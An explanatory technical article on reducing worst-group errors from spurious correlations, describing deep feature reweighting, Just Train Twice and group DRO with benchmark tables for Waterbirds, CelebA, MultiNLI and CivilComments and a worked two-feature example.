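# Last-layer retraining (DFR) and two-stage upweighting (JTT) for worst-group accuracy: how they work and when they suffice

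## Worst-group failures, group labels and the four standard benchmarks

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right label in a training set without being part of what the label means. A classifier that relies on such a pattern can do well on average but fail on the small share of cases where the pattern doesn't hold. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Just Train Twice (JTT) are two methods for reducing these failures. DFR keeps a trained network and refits only its final layer on balanced data. JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. Researchers usually compare both with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs far more labelling.

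The usual example is Waterbirds, an image set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto scenes of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so predicting from the background alone is right 95% of the time. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on these images. It reached 97.3% average accuracy, but only 72.6% on waterbirds over land and 73.3% on landbirds over water, compared with 96.3% on waterbirds over water and 99.3% on landbirds over land.

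Sagawa and colleagues calculate the 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds by weighting each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, and the four accuracies above do give 97.3% when weighted this way. The average therefore measures accuracy when the background is still a good guide to the label. Half of the test birds have the "wrong" background, so a plain count of correct test images would give about 86%.

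### Groups and objectives

A group is a subset of the data, usually all examples with a given class $y$ and a given value $a$ of a spurious attribute. A spurious attribute is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, while a core feature determines the label in every group. In the bird images, the background is the spurious attribute and the bird itself is the core feature, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A group label records which group an example belongs to. It takes more work to collect than a class label alone because someone has to annotate the attribute too. For online comments, Liu and colleagues point out, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

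Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the network parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples. If the groups do not overlap, that average is also a weighted sum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss on them. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. Those 56 get 1.2% of the weight, so a network that misclassified all of them could still reach 98.8% training accuracy.

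Worst-group accuracy (WGA) takes the group sizes out of the measurement. For a classifier $f_\theta$ it is the lowest accuracy over all groups:

$$\text{WGA}(\theta)=\min_{g}\ \Pr\left[f_\theta(x)=y \mid g\right]$$

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on DFR and JTT comes from Waterbirds and three larger datasets. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tabulates the groups in all four. Experiments on the two image datasets generally start from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet dataset. Those on the two text datasets start from the language model BERT.

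Waterbirds combines birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs with backgrounds from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Some of the labels are wrong, but LaBonte and colleagues leave them uncorrected to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. The background effect also appears in models not trained on Waterbirds. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that when multimodal language models are asked whether an image contains a waterbird, the accuracy of every model it examines differs between backgrounds. It also cautions that such models may err partly because the composite images look unnatural.

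CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to predict whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Only 2.0% of the men in the training set are blond, against 24.2% of the women, so gender nearly determines the label for men but not for women. The accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ERM network is similarly uneven, at 47.2% on blond men and at least 89% on each of the other three groups.

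The task in MultiNLI is to classify a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used negations, so the spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. The three classes, with and without a negation, make six groups. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues does worst on neutral pairs with a negation, at 67.9%, and scores 80.4% on the smallest group, entailments with a negation. Sagawa and colleagues made their own split of the dataset, with half the examples for training, because the official test set's labels are hidden and accuracy on it cannot be broken down by group.

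The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. Its correlation with toxicity is weaker than the spurious correlations in the other datasets. In the training set, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. Only 11% of comments are toxic, so the classes are very uneven.

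The counts below follow LaBonte and colleagues, with one correction. They give 2,225 for each landbird group in the Waterbirds test set, which looks like a typo for 2,255. *ExMap* (2024) gives 2,255, and the groups add up to the 5,794 test images only with that figure. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), who introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the four Waterbirds group sizes in the reverse order of the group names, which makes waterbirds on water look like the largest group.

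| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
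| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 | 886 |
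| | neutral | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neutral | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 | 1,148 |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | not toxic | no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | not toxic | identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 | 8,769 |

Waterbirds is the only one of the four whose validation set has a different mix of groups from its training set. Images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and 11% of the validation set, which contains more of them (133 against 56) although it is a quarter of the size. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set to get enough rare cases for a stable measurement. They also expected tuning on a skewed validation set to be harder and noisier. They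 could balance the backgrounds only because they were making the images themselves. The classes remain uneven, with landbirds making up 78% of the validation images. A method that fits part of its model on validation data therefore gets balanced backgrounds on Waterbirds without any rebalancing of its own, and its scores should be read with that advantage in mind.

Small test groups also make it hard to rank methods with similar scores. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues report a binomial standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 88.9% on this group. A two-point lead on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

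### Two ways of scoring CivilComments

The original scoring rule comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data. The rule combines each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White) with each of the two classes, and takes the lowest accuracy over these 16 groups. It splits by class as well as identity to balance the true positive and true negative rates for each identity. The groups overlap, so a toxic comment about Muslim women counts in two of them. A comment that mentions no identity counts in none, so mistakes on it do not affect the worst-group score. Under this rule, the ERM model of Liu and colleagues has an average accuracy of 92.6% and a WGA of 57.4%, and its worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians.

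The other version merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which leaves the four groups in the table. Merging can mask poor accuracy on a single identity. For group DRO, Liu and colleagues report 69.9% under the 16-group rule, while LaBonte and colleagues list 80.4% under the 4-group rule. These numbers come from different training runs, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is about ten points, more than the usual difference between competing methods, so scores from the two versions cannot be compared.

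It takes some care to tell which version a paper used. LaBonte and colleagues list the DFR paper among those that use four groups. But Kirichenko and colleagues write that they report the worst of 16 overlapping groups, and they explain how they balance data when a comment belongs to several, so their own account is the better guide. The groups used in training can also differ from those used in scoring. Liu and colleagues train group DRO on four groups, because the method is not designed for overlapping ones, and then score it on 16. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) also trains on four and scores on 16, but it defines its four using only toxicity and mentions of "Black". The 16-group score is still used, for instance in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

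### Group DRO

Group DRO keeps the group losses $L_g$ from the ERM objective but replaces their weighted sum with a maximum:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

The formula comes from requiring a model to do well under any mixture of the groups. For a fixed model, the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. If their loss is higher, the 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

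Sagawa and colleagues train a network this way by keeping a weight $q_g$ for every group. Each step draws an example, multiplies its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then takes a gradient step on the network parameters scaled by $q_g$. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence. The time for one pass over the data differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%. The main drawback is that the algorithm needs the group of every training example, though it does not need groups at test time.

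The objective alone turned out to be insufficient. A large network can fit every training example, and once all the losses are near zero the average and the maximum are both near their minimum. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO with standard settings, with a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty (a charge on large parameter values), and with early stopping after one pass over the image data or three over the text. These are the worst-group test accuracies, with ERM first in each cell and group DRO second:

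| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard regularization | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, both ERM and group DRO reach at least 99% accuracy on even the worst training group, so they fail only on new data. Group DRO still gains 17 points over ERM on Waterbirds with these settings, so "fails without regularization" is too strong for that dataset, though it holds for CelebA and MultiNLI. A strong penalty keeps the network from fitting every training example, and the objective then determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, the penalized ERM network has 35.7% accuracy on its worst training group, against 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty is 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1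 for CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001.

Small groups still overfit more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues add a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ tuned on validation data. This raises the worst-group accuracy of the strongly penalized Waterbirds model from 84.6% to 90.5%, while its average accuracy drops from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues both use these figures as their reference. The ERM baseline varies more, so a method's gain over ERM depends a good deal on which baseline it is compared with. On Waterbirds alone, ERM reaches 60.0% or 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues, depending on the tuning, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues.

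Someone with group labels could also sample all groups equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tried this and got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, close behind group DRO, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below ERM. Their theory partly explains these results. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex and bounded, the group DRO solution also minimizes the loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. The loss for a whole network is not convex, so such a weighting may not exist. Fitting a final linear layer on fixed features with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so the guarantee applies to DFR in principle, but it does not provide the right weights in advance.

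Group DRO can tolerate somewhat inaccurate group labels. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. WGA on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the exact attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, treat group DRO as the foundation for later methods but find it vulnerable when a minority group's few training examples do not represent that group well at test time.

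### Where the group labels go

Methods differ in which data need group labels and in what they do with them. Besides DFR and JTT, the comparison includes two later last-layer methods. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to held-out examples that the first model predicts poorly, and selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) picks out held-out examples that the model misclassifies or on which two models disagree. CelebA shows the scale of the difference:

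| Group labels on | Use of the labels | Methods | Group labels on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---:|
| All training data and the validation set | Training the network, then tuning | Group DRO | 182,637 |
| Validation set | Fitting the last layer, and tuning | DFR | 19,867 |
| Validation set | Tuning only | JTT, AFR, SELF | 19,867 |
| Nowhere | None | ERM and last-layer retraining with balanced classes, both at fixed settings | 0 |

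These amounts are for the standard data splits, and a method may need fewer labels. Leaving the training set unlabelled also avoids a larger share of the labelling on some datasets than on others. CelebA's validation set is about an eighth the size of its training set, while MultiNLI's is about two fifths.

DFR and JTT nominally need the same number of group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who holds group-labelled data should use it to fit a better model, not just to choose settings. The argument is strong when the labels already exist. It is weaker if tuning needs only a handful of them, since a handful may be too few to fit even one layer. For both uses, a practitioner has to know the spurious attribute before labelling groups, and Liu and colleagues point out that this may be the hard part in a real application.

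JTT also needs class labels for all its training data, and DFR needs them for its held-out data as well. According to LaBonte and colleagues, one version of SELF needs fewer than 3% of the held-out class labels. Even the methods in the last row of the table avoid needing group labels only while building the classifier. Measuring its worst-group accuracy still requires a test set with group labels.

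## Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data (DFR)

A network may misclassify waterbirds on land because it never learned good features of the bird, or because it learned them but its last layer gives more weight to the background. Bad weighting is much easier to fix, because the last layer is a single linear layer that turns features into class scores. Kirichenko and colleagues found that weighting is most of the problem on the standard benchmarks, so DFR retrains only the last layer.

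### The procedure

Write $z=e(x)$ for the feature vector that the feature extractor $e$ computes from an input $x$. The final layer computes the class scores $Wz+b$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. DFR leaves $e$ alone and replaces $W$ and $b$:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels or reweighting. Kirichenko and colleagues train ResNet-50 for 100 passes over Waterbirds and 50 over CelebA, and BERT for 5 passes over the text datasets, with no early stopping.
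2. Run the held-out examples through the network and store their feature vectors. Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set.
3. Build a balanced retraining set. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one on the retraining data.
5. Fit a new final layer from scratch by logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty.
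6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on 10 random subsets and average the weights. Since the layers are linear, this amounts to averaging their class scores, provided all ten share one scaling of the features.

Step 5 solves

$$\min_{W,b}\ \|W\|_1+C\sum_{i\in R}\ell(y_i,\,Wz_i+b)$$

where $R$ is the retraining set, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the classifier. A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty.

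$C$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half, fit the layer on one half with each of seven values of $C$ from 0.01 to 1, and keep the value with the highest WGA on the other half. They then refit on balanced subsets of the whole validation set. LaBonte and colleagues describe the original method as fitting on only half of the validation data, which is true only of the tuning stage. Because $C$ multiplies a sum over examples and the final fit uses about twice as many, the final fit is less regularized than the fits used to select $C$.

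The retraining sets are small. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has $4\times133=532$ images, while ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image. With more features than examples, there are usually infinitely many linear classifiers that label every retraining example correctly, and some of them still rely on the background. The penalty narrows the choice to classifiers that use few features. Removing it lowers WGA on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%.

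On CelebA the smallest group is the 182 blond men, so each fit uses 728 of the 19,867 validation images. The ten subsets share those 182 images but contain different members of the other groups, so averaging the fits uses more of the data. A single fit reaches 85% WGA and averaging three reaches 88.6%, but averaging more adds little. On MultiNLI, a balanced subset has 613 examples from each of the six groups, or 3,678 in total. On CivilComments, where the 16 groups overlap, Kirichenko and colleagues assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

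All these validation sets hold at least a hundred examples of the rarest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested DFR and other corrections with very little data and a strong spurious correlation in the validation set as well as the training set. They found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable. The shortage also leaves DFR with less data for retraining, since the rarest group limits the size of the retraining set.

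### A two-feature example

A small model shows why refitting the weights can be enough. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature is $x_c=y+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. The spurious feature $x_s$ equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_cx_c+w_sx_s$, and least squares chooses the weights that minimize

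$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-w_cx_c-w_sx_s)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $w_c$ and $w_s$ to zero gives two equations:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_c^2]\,w_c+\mathbb{E}[x_cx_s]\,w_s=\mathbb{E}[x_cy],\qquad \mathbb{E}[x_cx_s]\,w_c+\mathbb{E}[x_s^2]\,w_s=\mathbb{E}[x_sy]$$

Let $\rho=\mathbb{E}[x_sy]$, which is $0.95-0.05=0.9$ here. The noise is independent of everything else, so $\mathbb{E}[x_cx_s]$ is also $\rho$. The remaining terms are $\mathbb{E}[x_c^2]=1+1=2$, $\mathbb{E}[x_s^2]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_cy]=1$. The equations become

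$$2w_c+\rho w_s=1,\qquad \rho w_c+w_s=\rho$$

and their solution is

$$w_c=\frac{1-\rho^2}{2-\rho^2}=\frac{0.19}{1.19}\approx0.16,\qquad w_s=\frac{\rho}{2-\rho^2}=\frac{0.9}{1.19}\approx0.76$$

The spurious feature gets almost five times the weight of the core feature. A prediction is correct when $y$ times the score is positive. For a minority example, where $x_s=-y$, this product is $w_c(1+\varepsilon')-w_s$, where $\varepsilon'=y\varepsilon$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon$. It is positive only if $\varepsilon'$ exceeds $w_s/w_c-1\approx3.74$, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. For a majority example, $w_s$ is added instead of subtracted, so the prediction is almost always right. Accuracy is therefore about 0% on the minority groups, about 100% on the majority groups and 95% on average.

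When the groups are balanced, $x_s$ agrees with the label half of the time, so $\rho=0$ and the same formulas give $w_c=0.5$ and $w_s=0$. Each prediction now depends only on the core feature and is right when $\varepsilon'>-1$, which has probability 84%, so accuracy is 84% in all four groups. Only the weights on the two features have changed.

On data where the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, as it did originally, refitting lowers average accuracy from 95% to 84%. At that level of agreement, the spurious feature predicts the label more reliably than the core feature does, but the refitted classifier no longer uses it. If the spurious feature matched the label only half the time, the original classifier would score 50% and the refitted one would still score 84%.

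Least squares keeps the algebra short but makes the original failure look worse than logistic regression would. With unlimited data, logistic regression on the skewed groups gives weights of 2 and $\ln 19\approx2.94$, and accuracy is about 32% on the minority groups and 96% on average. On balanced data its weights are 2 and 0, and accuracy is again 84% in every group.

The example also leaves out the shortage of data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar model with many extra features that contain only noise. With enough of these, a linear classifier fitted to skewed data can rely on the spurious feature for the majority and use the noise features to memorize the minority. The paper traces this to the classifier's preference, under an $\ell_2$ penalty, for directions in which the features vary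 most. Step 4 of DFR equalizes the variance of individual features but leaves correlations between them, so some combinations of features still vary much more than others. Whitening also removes the correlations, and Holstege and colleagues report that it can improve DFR. Their theory does not cover the $\ell_1$ penalty that DFR uses.

### Evidence that ERM learns the core feature

For DFR to work on a real network, the feature vector has to contain the core feature even when the network's predictions follow the background. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by making new versions of Waterbirds. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training, and then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. These are the worst-group accuracies:

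| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 38.4% on ordinary images but 94% when the backgrounds are removed, which is 1.5 points below that of a network trained on images of birds without backgrounds. The two scores are minima over different groups, since without backgrounds the groups differ only in the type of bird, but this cannot account for a gap of 56 points.

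The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images is just 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on the standard 95% mix. An unfamiliar background can evidently cause errors even in a classifier that has not learned a shortcut, so a low worst-group score does not by itself show that a network has learned one.

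Reversing the task gives the same pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious attribute. A network trained only on images with matching birds and backgrounds scored 36.1% on its worst group of ordinary images, but 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. The networks are therefore not inherently biased toward backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a full image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-feature example has the same structure, since $w_cx_c$ and $w_sx_s$ contribute separately to the total. If the contributions add up this way, a new last layer can shrink the background's contribution while keeping the bird's.

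However, much of the information about birds came from ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with its original ImageNet features and no training on Waterbirds reaches 88.7% WGA after DFR, while one trained on Waterbirds from random weights reaches only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is a small number for learning features from scratch. The experiment shows that training on skewed data did not destroy the core feature, but it is weaker evidence that such training would create it.

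Group DRO's advantage over ERM also lay mostly in how its last layer weighted the features. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained networks with ERM and with group DRO, then refitted the last layer of each with DFR. On Waterbirds, the ERM network went from 68.8% to 91.1% WGA, while the group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across their six datasets, no specialized training method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new last layers.

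Some feature extractors are not good enough for DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks learned core features only weakly from artificial images where a very simple spurious feature always matched the label. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried DFR on medical data and concluded that a classifier can gain worst-group accuracy and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

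### Gains on the four benchmarks

The table shows Kirichenko and colleagues' results before and after DFR, averaged over five runs. Average accuracy is again weighted by each group's share of the training set. The last column shows results for a simplified version of DFR by LaBonte and colleagues.

| Dataset | WGA before | WGA after | Average before | Average after | WGA, simplified DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
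| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 81.8% (4 groups) |

Worst-group accuracy rises most on CelebA, by 41 points, and least on MultiNLI, by 9. Average accuracy falls by four or five points on three of the datasets and by less than one on MultiNLI. As in the two-feature example, part of this loss comes from ignoring an attribute that predicts the label in the training mix. The loss is far smaller than the 11 points in the example because the core features of real images and texts are much less noisy.

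LaBonte and colleagues made DFR easier to fit into an ordinary training program. They train the last layer by minibatch gradient descent, sample the groups equally often instead of discarding examples, and use a fixed $\ell_2$ penalty instead of tuning the strength of an $\ell_1$ penalty. They also keep half of the validation set for model selection, so their last layer is trained on less data. Their version comes within 1.3 points of the original on both image datasets but is 3.9 points lower on MultiNLI. The CivilComments figures cannot be compared because they use different scoring rules.

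Worst-group accuracy (WGA) after DFR depends much less on the first stage of training than WGA under ordinary ERM does. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%. Poor WGA under ERM is therefore weak evidence that a network's features are unusable.

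Refitting more of the network did not help. With the same balanced validation data, retraining the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, and retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%. Retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%, which is unsurprising with a few hundred images. Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet network on those images gave 89.3% and 84.4%, still below DFR. On Waterbirds, then, a good pretrained network and 532 balanced images are enough to get most of the final accuracy, even without the main training set.

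### Why the retraining data should be held out

Someone with group labels on the training set could draw the balanced subset from it, but the network has already fitted those images. Because the feature extractor has adapted to the particular minority-group images it saw, their feature vectors are easier to classify than those of new minority-group images, so a last layer fitted to them is not fitted to the kind of feature vectors it will receive at test time.

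Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed the mismatch by plotting the Waterbirds features in two dimensions. The minority features from the training set were distributed differently from those in the test set, while the held-out ones matched. They also ran DFR in a version that removes the minority groups from the data used to train the feature extractor. The last layer is then fitted to training data, but its minority examples are new to the network. The table compares worst-group accuracies:

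| Feature extractor trained on | Last layer fitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full training set | Training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Full training set | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training set without minorities | Training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

CelebA gives the clearest evidence that training images produce a worse last layer only because the network has already used them. The training set has 1,387 blond men and the validation set has 182, yet retraining the last layer on validation images gives worst-group accuracy 7.6 points higher than retraining it on training images. When the feature extractor has not seen the training images used for retraining, they give 89.0% instead of 80.7%.

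For Waterbirds the explanation is less convincing. Kirichenko and colleagues write that leaving out the minority groups beats ordinary training-set DFR on every dataset, but their figures for Waterbirds are 89.9% and 90.2%, a difference well within the noise. The validation set may do better there mainly because it has 133 waterbirds on land, while the training set has 56.

The last row is further evidence about features. Before DFR, the networks trained without minority groups had a WGA of 31.9% on Waterbirds, 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments. Refitting only the last layer raised these scores by 58 to 67 points. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a group-balanced validation set and using it for both tuning and retraining.

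### Earlier work on retraining classifiers

Keeping the features and refitting the classifier is an older idea than DFR. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied image datasets in which a few classes have over a thousand images each and others have as few as five. They found that ordinary sampling produced the best features and that the imbalance mostly harmed the classifier. Their classifier re-training method (cRT) freezes the features, resets the last layer and trains it for ten passes over the training data, drawing every class equally often. A lighter variant, learnable weight scaling, keeps the old weights and learns one multiplier per class. Classifier retraining remains competitive for rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that it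 still helps after training with a loss that already accounts for class frequencies.

Balancing classes does not directly address a spurious correlation. In the two-feature example, the classes are already balanced, so class balancing would leave the weights at 0.16 and 0.76. Using one multiplier per class would not help either, because it would scale the core and spurious weights together. Class balancing does change the data on CelebA, where blond people are a minority. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a WGA of 52.9% there for cRT and 35.6% for weight scaling.

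*Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) had already applied the idea to groups, and showed that a large network's bias against rare groups can come entirely from the classification layer. One of its two corrections freezes the features and retrains the classifier after dropping examples from the dominant groups. The other keeps the classifier but sets a separate decision threshold for each value of the attribute, so it requires the attribute of every new example. DFR differs from the retraining method mainly in using held-out data, and also in its strong $\ell_1$ penalty and averaging over subsets.

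Kirichenko and colleagues also stress that DFR drops examples to balance the groups, whereas cRT draws from the rare ones more often. When they retrained the last layer on CelebA's validation set and sampled the groups equally, WGA was 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. But they also trained this version with ten passes of gradient descent instead of penalized logistic regression. LaBonte and colleagues also sample the groups equally and get 87.0%, so sampling by itself cannot explain the 20-point gap.

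### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

DFR does not need group labels if someone can make images in which the spurious attribute is random. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-9, which has about 45,000 training images in nine broad classes. One version of the dataset places each object on the background of a randomly chosen image. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted three last layers to its features, one using the original images, one using the randomized images, and one using equal numbers of each. The layer fitted to the original images is the baseline, because the network's own last layer has different classes.

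The baseline scored 92% on objects against black but 86% on objects with random backgrounds, so its features described the objects better than its accuracy on random backgrounds indicated. Kirichenko and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds by placing each test object on seven new backgrounds. The baseline kept its original prediction in 87.5% of cases, the layer fitted to randomized images in 92.4%, and the layer fitted to both in 93.1%. On images whose background came from another class, the baseline predicted the background's class 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% and 11.7% for the two new layers, so about three quarters of these errors remained. Accuracy on the original images dropped slightly because their backgrounds help to identify the class.

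The texture experiment was a harder test. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict, as in an image of a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions on such images that follow the shape. Stylized ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet with the textures replaced by those of paintings, so only shape reliably indicates the class. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on these images and compared it with networks that had all their layers trained on them. They also measured accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, and ImageNet-C, which contains images corrupted by, for example, blur or noise.

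| Layers trained | Images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | Original | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| All | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| All | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Last only | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

Refitting the last layer on stylized images raises shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on them. It also lowers accuracy by 11 points on ordinary ImageNet and by three on ImageNet-C. Refitting on both kinds of image is a better compromise. Accuracy falls 1.5 points on ImageNet but rises 3.4 on ImageNet-R, and the results are close to those of full training on the same mixture everywhere except ImageNet-C. Once the features are stored, the fit takes minutes on a single graphics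 processor, even with more than a million images.

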